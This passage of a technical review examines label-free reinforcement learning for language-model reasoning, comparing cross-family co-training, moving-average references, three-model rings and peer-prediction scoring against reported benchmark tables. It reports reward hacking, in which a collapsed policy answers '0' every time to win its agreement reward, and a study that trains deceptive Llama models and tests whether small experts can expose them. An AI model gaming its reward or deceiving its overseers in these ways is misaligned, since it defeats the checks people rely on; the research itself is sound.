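The paper credits the disagreement, but the Qwen partner was also much better at mathematics (about 65% against 48% in the overlap test). Llama therefore received labels from Qwen that were both more accurate and more independent than those from its copy, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would pair Llama with an equally accurate model from another family.

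One pair of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, has an even larger gap in strength. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B alongside InternVL3.5-2B, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B alongside InternVL3.5-8B, using eight samples per question and one pass through the data. They count Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 as separate families because their vision encoders and language models differ. Each row below is an average over four visual mathematics benchmarks, and the two training sets are open-r1 and MMR1.

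| Model | Training set | Untrained | Own votes | Partner's votes | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | open-r1 | 39.7 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MMR1 | 39.7 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | open-r1 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 47.9 | 48.1 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | MMR1 | 43.5 | 47.9 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | open-r1 | 51.9 | 48.0 | 54.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMR1 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 53.6 | 53.5 |
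| InternVL3.5-8B | open-r1 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | MMR1 | 71.4 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 74.0 |

The Qwen models scored an average of 2.6 points higher when trained on their partner's votes than on their own, and the InternVL models scored 0.1 points higher. More than half of the Qwen advantage comes from one run, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on its own votes and finished below its untrained score. In both pairs, the weaker model benefited from its partner's votes, and the stronger one scored about the same with either set of votes.

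InternVL3.5-8B took its labels from a partner about 20 points weaker and still improved as much as it did when trained on its own votes. A frozen reference that weak would probably have made it worse, but this partner was learning from InternVL at the same time. During the larger pair's run on open-r1, the accuracy of the exchanged labels rose steadily while the two models stayed well short of full agreement.

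### Matching the compute

Training two models takes twice the compute of training one, and a second model allows a joint vote at test time. To rule out both as explanations for any gain, Yang and colleagues trained each model separately with TTRL on the same prompts. Every method then voted over eight answers per test question, either all from a single model or four from each member of a pair. The averages below cover GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC.

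| Tested model | Average, own votes | Average, partner's votes | MATH-500, own votes | MATH-500, partner's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 | 65.9 | 68.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.8 | 59.9 | 56.0 | 58.8 |
| Both 3B models voting | 64.9 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 73.0 | 80.2 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.5 | 63.6 | 59.6 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B voting | 69.7 | 72.3 | 76.4 | 76.8 |

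Co-training was ahead on every average, so the extra compute doesn't explain the gains. The lead varied a lot, though. It was 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-3B, whose co-trained version did worse than its TTRL version on two of the three benchmarks.

The 10-point lead for Llama-3.2-3B comes mostly from one unexpectedly low score. The TTRL version got 65.7% on GSM8K with a vote over eight samples. In the main comparison, it got 77.9% with a single sample, and the untrained model got 73.6%. Voting normally raises accuracy, so the two TTRL scores probably come from different checkpoints, and the lower one may come from a run that had begun to fail.

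Pooling the two co-trained models at test time helped only the 3B pair. With the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B alone was slightly more accurate than Qwen and Llama together (73.0% against 72.3%). A partner from another family can therefore help during training without improving accuracy at test time.

### Three models in a ring

Yang and colleagues also trained models in groups of three, using the ring described earlier. Each group contained Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and one of Qwen3-1.7B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini or IBM's Granite-3.3-2B. The results for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B come from the group with Qwen3-1.7B.

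| Model | Untrained | Own votes | Ring | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 48.5 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 44.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.1 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.7 | 51.4 | 52.6 | 51.4 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 36.6 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 39.5 |

Four of the five models did better when trained in the ring than on their own votes, by 1.2 to 1.6 points, and Qwen3-1.7B did equally well either way. Granite's run on its own votes collapsed, so Yang and colleagues used the best checkpoint from before the collapse. They describe the ring as a proof of concept, and it extends the result to two more families.

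A third model doesn't clearly improve on a pair. Llama-3.2-3B scored 44.7% in the ring and 43.9% in the pair with rephrased questions, while Qwen2.5-3B scored 48.5% and 49.3%. The ring also doesn't test a larger reference pool, because each model's label comes from its neighbour alone. The label is therefore only as accurate as that one model and doesn't get the benefits of a three-way vote that Liu's law describes. An error can also spread around the ring and back to the model that made it, though it has to be the majority answer in each model along the way.

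### Fine-tuning on a cross-family vote

Liu used a pool that votes, but in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler kind of training. The policy answers each question several times, the trainer keeps the answers that match a target, and the policy then trains to reproduce them. Answers that don't match aren't penalized. Liu ran the procedure only once, so the labels couldn't deteriorate as the policy changed. The test can therefore show whether the labels are useful, but not whether they prevent collapse.

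Liu sampled eight solutions from the policy for each of 6,000 GSM8K problems and kept up to two per problem. Liu compared three targets: the policy's own majority answer, the consensus of three models from other families (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B), and the answer key. The table gives the change in accuracy after fine-tuning, in points.

| Policy | Benchmark | Own majority | Cross-family consensus | Answer key |
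|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH-500 | +1.5 | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | −2.3 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GPQA | −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | +9.0 | +8.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | +3.7 | +5.7 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | +3.3 | +2.7 | +2.7 |

For the 1.5B policy, using the consensus of other model families as the target gave most of the improvement on MATH-500 that the answer key gave, while using the policy's own majority answer gave much less. At 7B the two targets performed about the same. Liu writes that the cross-family target matches or beats the policy's own majority on every benchmark, but at 7B the policy's own majority was ahead by half a point on MATH-500 and by 0.6 points on GPQA. No target, including the answer key, improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already solved 76% of MATH-500 before this training.

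Liu's explanation is that a stronger policy's own samples are already reliable, while a weak policy reinforces its own mistakes. A simpler explanation that fits equally well is that the small policy gained from better labels rather than more independent ones. Both experiments used the same three reference models, which were much larger than the 1.5B policy but at most about as large as the 7B one.

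Liu ran each arm once and treats differences of less than a point as noise, but larger differences may be noise too. At 7B, training on the cross-family consensus beat training on the answer key by 4 points on GSM8K, the source of the training problems, even though a consensus label can't be more accurate than the key. At 1.5B, the 3-point gap on MATH-500 between the two label-free targets is about 15 questions.

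### Mixed groups that learn from more than a vote

*CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a group of different models on each other's output without a simple agreement reward. The models discuss a question, a language model judges the exchange, and its scores are turned into rewards. The paper reports that the method scales well as the number and diversity of agents increase.

Yang and colleagues compared their co-training method with CoMAS, following the CoMAS evaluation procedure and starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Across seven benchmarks, training with a partner from another family scored 63.0%, CoMAS 58.9%, training with the policy's own votes 58.2% and the untrained model 56.9%. Nearly half of the lead over CoMAS came from MATH-500, where the scores were 68.6% and 55.8%. They took the CoMAS scores from its paper instead of rerunning it, so differences in set-up may account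 for part of the gap. Co-training needed two models and no judge, while CoMAS used four models.

The other method comes from Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*. Three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, answer a question in turn, and each sees the answers before its own. The last response serves as the group's answer. For every earlier response, they compute how much it helps to predict the last one:

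r = log p(last response | question, own response) − log p(last response | question)

Each model then trains on its own response with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(r/3)). A response with r = 0 gets a weight of 0.5, one with r = 3 gets 0.27 and one with r = −3 gets 0.73. Models whose responses already point towards the group's answer therefore change less.

After five rounds, accuracy had risen by an average of 3.0 points on SimulEq (simultaneous equations), 2.2 on the integer-answer problems in MATH-500 and 4.3 on MultiArith (arithmetic word problems). All three model families improved on all three benchmarks. Most of the gains are similar in size to the standard deviation across random seeds (1 to 3 points), but Llama's 7.7-point gain on MultiArith was well above it. The models trained on the test questions, without the answers.

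It isn't obvious why the weighting should work. The update makes a model's own response more likely, most strongly when that response fits the group's answer least, so it seems to reinforce outliers. The benefit may come from the sequence, since later models read the earlier responses before writing their own.

Before training, a plain vote of their three models got 25.8% on MATH-500, while Qwen alone got 32.6%, so the vote would have been a poor source of labels for Qwen. Fine-tuning on majority-vote answers improved accuracy by only about 0.5 points on average, compared with about 3 for the weighted method, and lowered Qwen's score on two of the three benchmarks.

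Feng and colleagues also let every model choose among each model's candidate answers by assigning them probabilities. In most cases, a model other than the one that wrote the candidates chose best. This supports using a different model as the reference, though not necessarily one from another family. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are from the same family, also both improved when they trained together, and the experiments don't directly compare mixed-family and single-family groups of equal strength.

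### Single runs and scores above the answer key

Yang and colleagues report one score for each model and method, with no spread across training seeds. Their baselines give a rough idea of the noise. Training with a reference model from another family and rephrased questions beat training with the answer key on all four language models, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. In a few cases, training on the policy's own majority answers also beat the answer key. For example, Qwen2.5-3B scored 66.4% on MATH-500 with its own majority answers and 64.6% with the correct ones.

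Majority answers can't be more accurate than a correct key, so a less accurate reward did better than a more accurate one. Chance or a poorly tuned answer-key run is a better explanation than any benefit from training on wrong pseudo-labels. If all 12 responses to a hard question are wrong, the key gives every response 0 and the question has no effect, while a pseudo-label can still reward some of them. But that update reinforces a wrong answer, so it is unlikely to produce gains. Without GPQA, the answer key was ahead on Qwen2.5-7B, by 63.5% to 62.8%.

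Scores also vary without retraining. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, scored the same checkpoint twice on MATH-500 with four samples per question and got 74.85% and 73.90%. They treat differences of one or two points as unresolved unless a paired comparison rules out a difference of zero. By that standard, the 1.9-point difference between the bottom and top of Yang and colleagues' ladder, averaged over four models, is borderline, and most differences between neighbouring steps are too small to interpret.

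### The random-reward objection

The gains might also have little to do with the labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor, citing earlier work, warn that reinforcement learning can improve Qwen models even when the rewards are random. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so such a gain must come from the training procedure. Any study that reports only how much a Qwen model improved over its untrained version is open to this objection.

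To measure the effect, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH problems from levels 3 to 5, as Yang and colleagues did. Each run lasted 100 updates, and only the reward differed. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.9% with the answer key and to 76.8% with their own reward, which comes from a judge model that never sees the key. With a coin-flip reward it rose by 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper promotes the company's own judge model, but the coin-flip result doesn't depend on that judge. The result suggests that random rewards don't help every Qwen model, though they may still help Qwen2.5, the generation used in most of the experiments above.

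Yang and colleagues ran no random-reward control. Their untrained baseline for Qwen2.5-7B also looks low. The model solved only 58.6% of MATH-500, but about 65% of level 3 to 5 problems in the overlap test, even though MATH-500 includes easier levels. The difference probably comes from the prompt or the grading, and a model can close such a gap in training just by learning to present its answers in the expected form.

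The comparison between the policy's own votes and a partner's votes is safer, because both runs use the same policy and procedure and would share any gain that doesn't depend on the labels. On that comparison, the Llama models have the clearest results on MATH-500:

| Model | Untrained | Own votes | Answer key | Partner's votes, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.8 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
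| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 55.6 |

The leads over the policy's own votes, 5.0 and 4.6 points, amount to about 25 and 23 questions out of 500. Llama-3.2-3B led by 4.0 points in the three-model ring, and the two Llama models led by 2.8 and 2.4 points when Yang and colleagues matched the compute and voted over eight samples. Because these results all go in the same direction, they are more convincing together than any one alone. The leads over the answer key are only 7 and 12 questions, so it's safer to conclude that the Llama models learned about as much from a Qwen partner as from the correct answers.

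Their advantage didn't extend to programming. Averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, both Llama models did about as well with their own votes as with a partner's, while the Qwen models gained 1.5 and 2.8 points from the partner.

Contamination could still affect the Llama results through the reference model. MATH has been public since 2021, so a Qwen model may have seen some of the training problems and their solutions during pretraining. If it had, some of its votes would be memorized answers, and Llama would learn from more accurate labels than Qwen could produce on new questions. The experiments can't rule this out because every mixed group that Yang and colleagues trained included a Qwen model.

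## Training with the policy's own earlier checkpoints as reference

Zhang and colleagues' Co-rewarding-II doesn't need to train a partner model. Its reference is a copy of the policy that GRPO already keeps for its penalty, with weights that slowly follow the policy's. But the copy has to write eight responses to every question, so a run generates twice as many responses as self-rewarding with eight samples.

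### How the reference follows the policy

Each training step covers 128 questions and goes like this:

1. The policy samples eight responses to each question.
2. The reference's weights move a little towards the policy's current weights.
3. The reference samples eight responses to the same questions, and its most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. GRPO updates the policy on the agreement reward.

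The rule for step 2 applies to every weight separately:

new reference weight = α × old reference weight + (1 − α) × policy weight

Suppose a weight is 0 in both models, and the policy changes it to 1 and leaves it there. With α = 0.99, the reference's version of this weight is 0.01 after one step, 0.10 after ten and 0.63 after 100. It reaches one half after about 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5.

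Zhang and colleagues don't keep α fixed. They raise it from 0.99 to 0.9999 on a cosine schedule, so the reference follows the policy fairly quickly at first and then hardly at all:

α at step k = 1 − (0.9999 − 0.99)/2 × (1 + cos(πk/K))

K is the number of steps in the run. The formula as printed gives values from 0.9901 to exactly 1, but the difference is too small to matter.

The schedule keeps the reference closer to the untrained model than the 69-step figure suggests. The runs last 170 to 220 steps on MATH and 300 to 330 on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 competition problems. If we multiply out the values of α for a 320-step run, about 20% of the final reference's weights come from the untrained model, 55% from the policy in the first half of the run and 25% from the policy in the second half. In a 200-step run, the untrained model still contributes about 37%. A model's answers don't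 change in proportion to its weights, so these shares are only a rough guide to how far the reference's behaviour lags.

### What the lag prevents

Zhang and colleagues show an answer from a policy that collapsed while training on its own votes. The question asks for m + n, where m/n is the simplified form of a nested fraction. The policy correctly simplified the fraction to 109/33 and added 109 and 33 to get 142, but gave 0 as its final answer. It had learned that giving the same final answer every time earns the full reward.

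This kind of collapse can lower scores on some tests and not others. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on DAPO-14k using its own votes, scored 73.4% on MATH-500 before collapse and 2.8% after. Its score on CRUX, which tests reasoning about short programs, barely changed (53.0% to 52.8%), probably because grading there doesn't depend on the answer format that the policy had learned to exploit.

With a lagged reference, this shortcut earns no reward at first. Under self-rewarding, "0" earns the reward as soon as it becomes the policy's most common answer. With the moving average, the reference's most common answer is still 142, so a response ending in "0" earns nothing. Each policy update reaches the reference only at the next step, with a weight of 1% or less, so the policy would have to keep giving the unrewarded answer for dozens of steps before it became the reference's most common answer too.

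### What the lag can't correct

The reference starts as an exact copy of the policy, so it starts with the same errors. If the policy's usual answer to a question is wrong at the beginning, the reference votes for that answer and the policy is rewarded for giving it. In the equations behind Theorem 1, the reference's votes likewise push a policy that starts below one half further down, and the reference then follows it.

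A lagged copy is also less independent than a separately trained copy, because it is only an earlier version of the policy. It gives no protection against an error that develops slowly, since an error that spreads over 100 steps has time to enter the reference.

The policy can therefore correct its starting errors only through training on other questions, which can change its answer to this one. This effect may be large enough to matter. For Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, a frozen copy of the starting model answered only about 25% of the training questions correctly, yet the moving-average reference became steadily more accurate during the run.

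### Results on Qwen3-8B-Base

Zhang and colleagues compared Co-rewarding-II with training on the policy's own majority vote and with training on the answer key. They also tried a frozen copy of the untrained model. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on the 7,500 questions of MATH.

| Source of the label | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
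| Own votes | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Frozen reference | 79.2 | 89.5 | 51.5 | 14.0 |
| Moving-average reference | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |

The moving-average reference beat the policy's own votes on three of the four tests. Its 2.7-point lead on GSM8K, about 35 questions, is more substantial than its lead on MATH-500, which is only five questions out of 500. It trailed on AIME 2024 by less than half a question out of 30.

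Co-rewarding-II also beat training with the answer key on GSM8K, by 5.2 points, and the paper presents this as evidence that a model can sometimes learn as well without labels. But training with the policy's own votes also beat the answer key there, and GSM8K problems are easier than the training problems. The result therefore probably reflects how the models generalize to a different kind of question rather than the quality of the labels. Training with the answer key did better on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

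Training on the correct answers has a clearer advantage over the moving-average reference on DAPO-14k. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 86.6% with the correct answers and 80.6% with the reference on MATH-500, and 24.6% and 16.4% on AIME 2024.

### Frozen against moving

The frozen reference is the extreme case α = 1. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two models and two training sets. The table below shows the average scores over the same four mathematics tests.

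| Policy and training set | Own votes | Frozen reference | Moving-average reference | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 38.8 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | 35.0 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 40.7 |

The moving average beat the frozen copy in all four comparisons, by 1.3 to 2.8 points. Each lead is small and could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain all four.

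A policy can learn from a frozen copy of itself because a majority vote over eight samples is usually more accurate than a single sample. The policy can learn to give in one attempt the answer that its starting version reached by voting, but after that it gains nothing more from the frozen copy. The frozen copy's labels stayed about as accurate as they were at the start, while the moving average's labels improved along with the policy.

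Freezing the reference also changes the effect of GRPO's penalty, which keeps the policy close to the same reference copy. A frozen copy holds the policy near its untrained weights, while a moving one lets it change more. The comparison can't separate the effect of better labels from the effect of this looser constraint, but the labels are the likelier cause because the penalty is weak (a coefficient of 0.001).

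The ablation compares the chosen schedule only with a fixed reference. The schedule did better, but we don't know whether a reference that followed the policy twice as fast would have produced better labels or collapsed. Anyone training for much longer would have to test other speeds, because 0.99 and 0.9999 give a very different reference after 3,000 steps than after 300.

### Where the gains are largest

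Zhang and colleagues trained six models on MATH. Averaged over the four mathematics tests, the moving-average reference did better than the policy's own votes for four of the models, by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and worse for Qwen2.5-3B (by 0.4 points) and Qwen3-1.7B-Base (by 0.3).

The gap is much larger when self-rewarding collapses early. After training on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 91.9% on GSM8K with the moving-average reference and 64.1% with its own votes. The 64.1% comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, and the same run later fell to 4.9%. In this case, the moving-average reference helped mostly by letting training continue for longer.

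The training curves fit this explanation. On DAPO-14k, the accuracy of the policy's own votes rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. Co-rewarding-II stayed stable for every model and training set that Zhang and colleagues tried. Their version with paraphrased questions, in which the current policy still produces the labels, was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k.

The lag was less useful in a test where the models trained directly on the AMC questions, without the answers, and then answered them again. For both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B-Base, training on the policy's own votes gave higher average accuracy than the moving-average reference, by 0.4 to 3.1 points depending on the number of samples. However, when each model answered every question 64 times, those trained with the moving-average reference got at least one answer right on more questions (88.0% against 85.5% for Qwen2.5-7B,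 and 91.6% against 85.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base). This suggests their answers stayed more varied, which is useful if training continues.

### A rerun by a competing team

Yang and colleagues, who had no stake in the success of Co-rewarding-II, tested it as a baseline for their own method. The table gives their averages over seven benchmarks. The last two columns show by how much the moving-average reference outperformed the policy's own votes on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC, the three mathematics tests that both teams used.

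| Policy | Seven tests, own votes | Seven tests, moving average | Lead on three tests, Yang and colleagues | Lead on three tests, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.3 | 45.6 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.1 | 41.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9 | 55.8 | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.1 | 46.6 | −0.6 | no data |

In the rerun, Co-rewarding-II beat self-rewarding, which uses the policy's own votes, on two of the four models but was 0.4 points worse on average. The two sets of results are closer than the averages suggest. Both teams found that Co-rewarding-II did worse than self-rewarding on Qwen2.5-3B and better on Qwen2.5-7B. They disagree about Llama-3.2-3B, though both found Co-rewarding-II about three points ahead there on MATH-500.

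Several differences in the set-up could explain the remaining gap.

- Length of training: Yang and colleagues went through levels 3 to 5 of MATH twice. If those problems came from the 7,500-question training split, the run had at most 117 steps, and on the original schedule the final reference would still be more than half the untrained model. It would have behaved more like the frozen copy, which did worse in the ablation. A short run also gives self-rewarding less time to collapse.
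- Samples: Yang and colleagues drew 12 responses per question instead of eight, which makes every majority vote a little more reliable, including the policy's own.
- Grading: the teams used different test software and sampling temperatures. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.8% on GSM8K in Yang and colleagues' tests and 24.7% in Zhang and colleagues', while on MATH-500 the order was reversed (58.6% and 69.4%). After training on its own votes, the same model scored 74.4% on MATH-500 in both. Gains over the untrained model therefore can't be compared between the papers, but differences between trained models probably can.
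- Choice of tests: three of the seven benchmarks measure programming, and Co-rewarding-II did badly on one of them. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.4% with the moving-average reference and 24.3% with its own votes. This one test took about 1.3 points off the model's seven-test average.

Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, and in both papers the team's own method came out ahead. Zhang and colleagues had more reason than Yang and colleagues to find good settings for a moving average. Neither team reports repeated training runs, so a gap of one or two points may be due to chance.

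The rerun provides little evidence about stability, which is the main reason to use a lagged reference. In describing how baselines collapsed, Yang and colleagues name TTRL, RENT and Intuitor but not Co-rewarding-II. Their TTRL scores probably predate the collapse, so the comparison also leaves out the failure that the lag is supposed to prevent.

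## Training with a reference smaller or larger than the policy

A moving-average reference is always the same size as the policy, but a trainer can also choose a smaller or larger model from the same family, such as a 3-billion-parameter Qwen reference for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The overlap test gave little reason to expect much benefit from this, since Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B shared nearly as many errors as two samples from the same model.

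### Two sizes of Qwen trained together

Yang and colleagues trained these two models on each other's majority answers. The table gives averages over their seven benchmarks.

| Policy | Untrained | Own votes | Partner's votes | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 57.9 |

Compared with training on its own votes, the 7B model gained 2.5 points with the weaker 3B model as its partner, while the 3B model gained only 0.5 with the 7B model. We would expect the opposite if references helped mainly by correcting mistakes. In the overlap test, which used single answers, the 7B model was right and the 3B model wrong on about 19% of the questions, and the reverse was true on about 5%, so the 7B model could correct far more of its partner's mistakes.

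Even with correct labels on every question (the answer-key column), the small model reached only 47.4%. A better reference could therefore add little, which probably explains the small model's result. That score isn't a hard limit, because the same model reached 49.3% with a Llama partner and rephrased questions, but differences of this size may be noise.

The 7B model may have gained mostly from more stable training, since it collapsed when trained on its own votes. Qwen2.5-3B did not collapse in the same way, so it had less to gain from a stable reference. In the vision-language pairs, the weaker model benefited and the stronger one neither gained nor lost, so there is no general rule about which partner gains more.

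### A small teacher that doesn't learn

Yang and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-3B supply labels for the 7B model without learning from it in return. Burns and colleagues introduced this kind of set-up in 2023 as *weak-to-strong generalization*, which *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes as training a stronger model on supervision from a weaker one. The table compares the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

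| Source of the labels | Does the source learn too? | Seven-test average |
|---|---|---|
| Own votes | yes | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | no | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | yes | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 58.2 |
| Answer key | no | 57.9 |

With the fixed 3B teacher, the 7B policy finished far above the teacher's untrained score of 42.1%. Under the equations for a frozen reference, the policy eventually adopts its reference's answers, which would have made the 7B model worse. Two passes through the data are too few for this to happen. Most of the teacher's mistakes also probably did little harm, since the two models gave the same wrong answer on only 3.8% of questions in the overlap test, although the 3B model was wrong on about half.

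Letting the 3B model learn added another 1.6 points, probably because its labels improved during the run.

### Size against family

Model family may not explain all of Llama-3.1-8B's 0.8-point lead over the co-trained 3B model, because Llama is also larger, is instruction-tuned, and starts with a higher seven-test average (44.7% versus 42.1%).

An 8B reference from another family and a 3B reference from the policy's family were both weaker than the policy, but both helped and led to similar scores. Parameter count alone therefore seems to matter little. This suggests that size matters mainly through its effect on the reference's accuracy and the errors it shares with the policy, which a trainer can measure directly.

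Each score comes from a single run, and Yang and colleagues report only the averages for the runs with two sizes of Qwen. One benchmark can move an average like this by more than 0.8 points, as LiveCodeBench did in the rerun of the moving-average method.

Yang and colleagues didn't report results with Llama as a fixed teacher, which would have separated the effect of family from the effect of co-training. They also didn't try a reference much larger than the policy, although anyone who could run a 70B model would probably consider using it to label data for a 7B one.

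### Scoring answers with a very small model

A model with 135 million parameters would make a very poor reference for an agreement reward, because it would rarely give the right answer to a hard question. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) found another use for a model this small by adapting *peer prediction*, a technique economists developed to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check.

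Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. A separate model, the *expert*, then estimates how likely one participant's answer is, with and without having read another's. The score for answer A, judged by how well it helps to predict answer B, is

score of A = log P(B | A) − log P(B)

The expert assigns each probability to the full text of B. Suppose the expert gives B a probability of 2% without seeing A and 10% after seeing it. A's score is then log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61. If A is misleading and lowers the probability to 1%, its score is log(0.01/0.02) = −0.69. Each participant's total is the sum of its scores against the other participants.

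An agreement reward requires two answers to match, but here A can score above zero even when B's answer is different, as long as A's answer makes B's easier to predict. For example, someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess which mistakes other people will make. The score also works on long explanations, which a simple vote can't compare.

Feng and colleagues computed almost the same quantity for their three small models, but they gave less weight to responses with high scores, whereas Qiu and colleagues reward high scores.

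Under the first theorem, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. The proof assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. The expected score is then the mutual information between the two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Distorting an answer can't add information, so it can't raise the expected score. A second theorem relaxes the assumption of shared beliefs but requires many participants and experts.

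"Honest" in this proof means that a model reports what it believes, even if the belief is false. Two models with the same misconception predict each other well, so they can both earn high scores for a wrong answer. Peer prediction therefore doesn't remove the shared-error floor.

### Repairing an 8B model with a 135M expert

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then tried to reverse the effect. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079. SmolLM-135M scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question formed a pair. They trained the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

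This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than pairs chosen by an LLM that graded each answer from 1 to 10, even when that LLM was Mistral-7B.

The experiment shows that the method can repair a model, but the same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama. Qiu and colleagues consider the recovery a sign that the score is robust to optimization pressure. However, the pairs were fixed before training, so the policy couldn't search for new answers that exploit the expert, as it could in reinforcement learning.

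### What happens as the size gap widens

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it usually worked better as the size gap widened.

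Their explanation is that a capable expert can work out much of the answer alone, so it learns little from another participant's answer. A weak expert depends on that answer, so an honest answer is much more useful to it than a misleading one.

An agreement reward has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and many wrong answers are honest mistakes. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct, where 0 means no relation. The participating models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

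| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 360M | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5B | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1B | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3B | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7B | −0.160 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction worked best with the 0.5B expert, and its scores with the 3B and 7B experts were worse than useless. The 7B judge outperformed every peer-prediction expert, so on this test a trainer with a trustworthy 7B model would do better to use it as a judge.

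All the correlations are weak. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but a score that perfectly separated right from wrong would typically still have a correlation of about 0.8. The scores are more useful when averaged. Across subject areas, the average score had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, but −0.56 in general knowledge.

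The advantage of small experts doesn't decline steadily with expert size either. When an honest and a deceptive Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, the honest one scored higher on 78.5% of them with a 360M expert, 80.3% with a 0.5B expert, 44.3% with a 3B expert and 74.1% with a 7B expert.

### Why the 135M model is usable

Such a small model is useful more because of the scoring rule than because of its size. As an ordinary judge, the same 135M model could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and training on its grades worked worse than peer prediction. Small size helps only with this rule, because the expert then relies more on the answers it reads.

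The 135M model also isn't a reference in the usual sense, because the reward depends on the other participants' answers rather than its own. In the training experiment, those answers came from copies of an 8B model. Peer prediction therefore shows that a tiny model can compare the answers of capable models, not that it can replace a capable reference.

The choice of participants still matters. With Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones when they made up at least half of a group of four. A 360M expert still favoured the honest models in an even split, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The method is probably also vulnerable to mistakes that most of a reference pool shares. However, Qiu and colleagues found the same advantage for small experts when the participants came from three model families and half were deceptive, so the method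 doesn't depend on an honest majority of near-identical models.

### Rewarding text that another model finds likely

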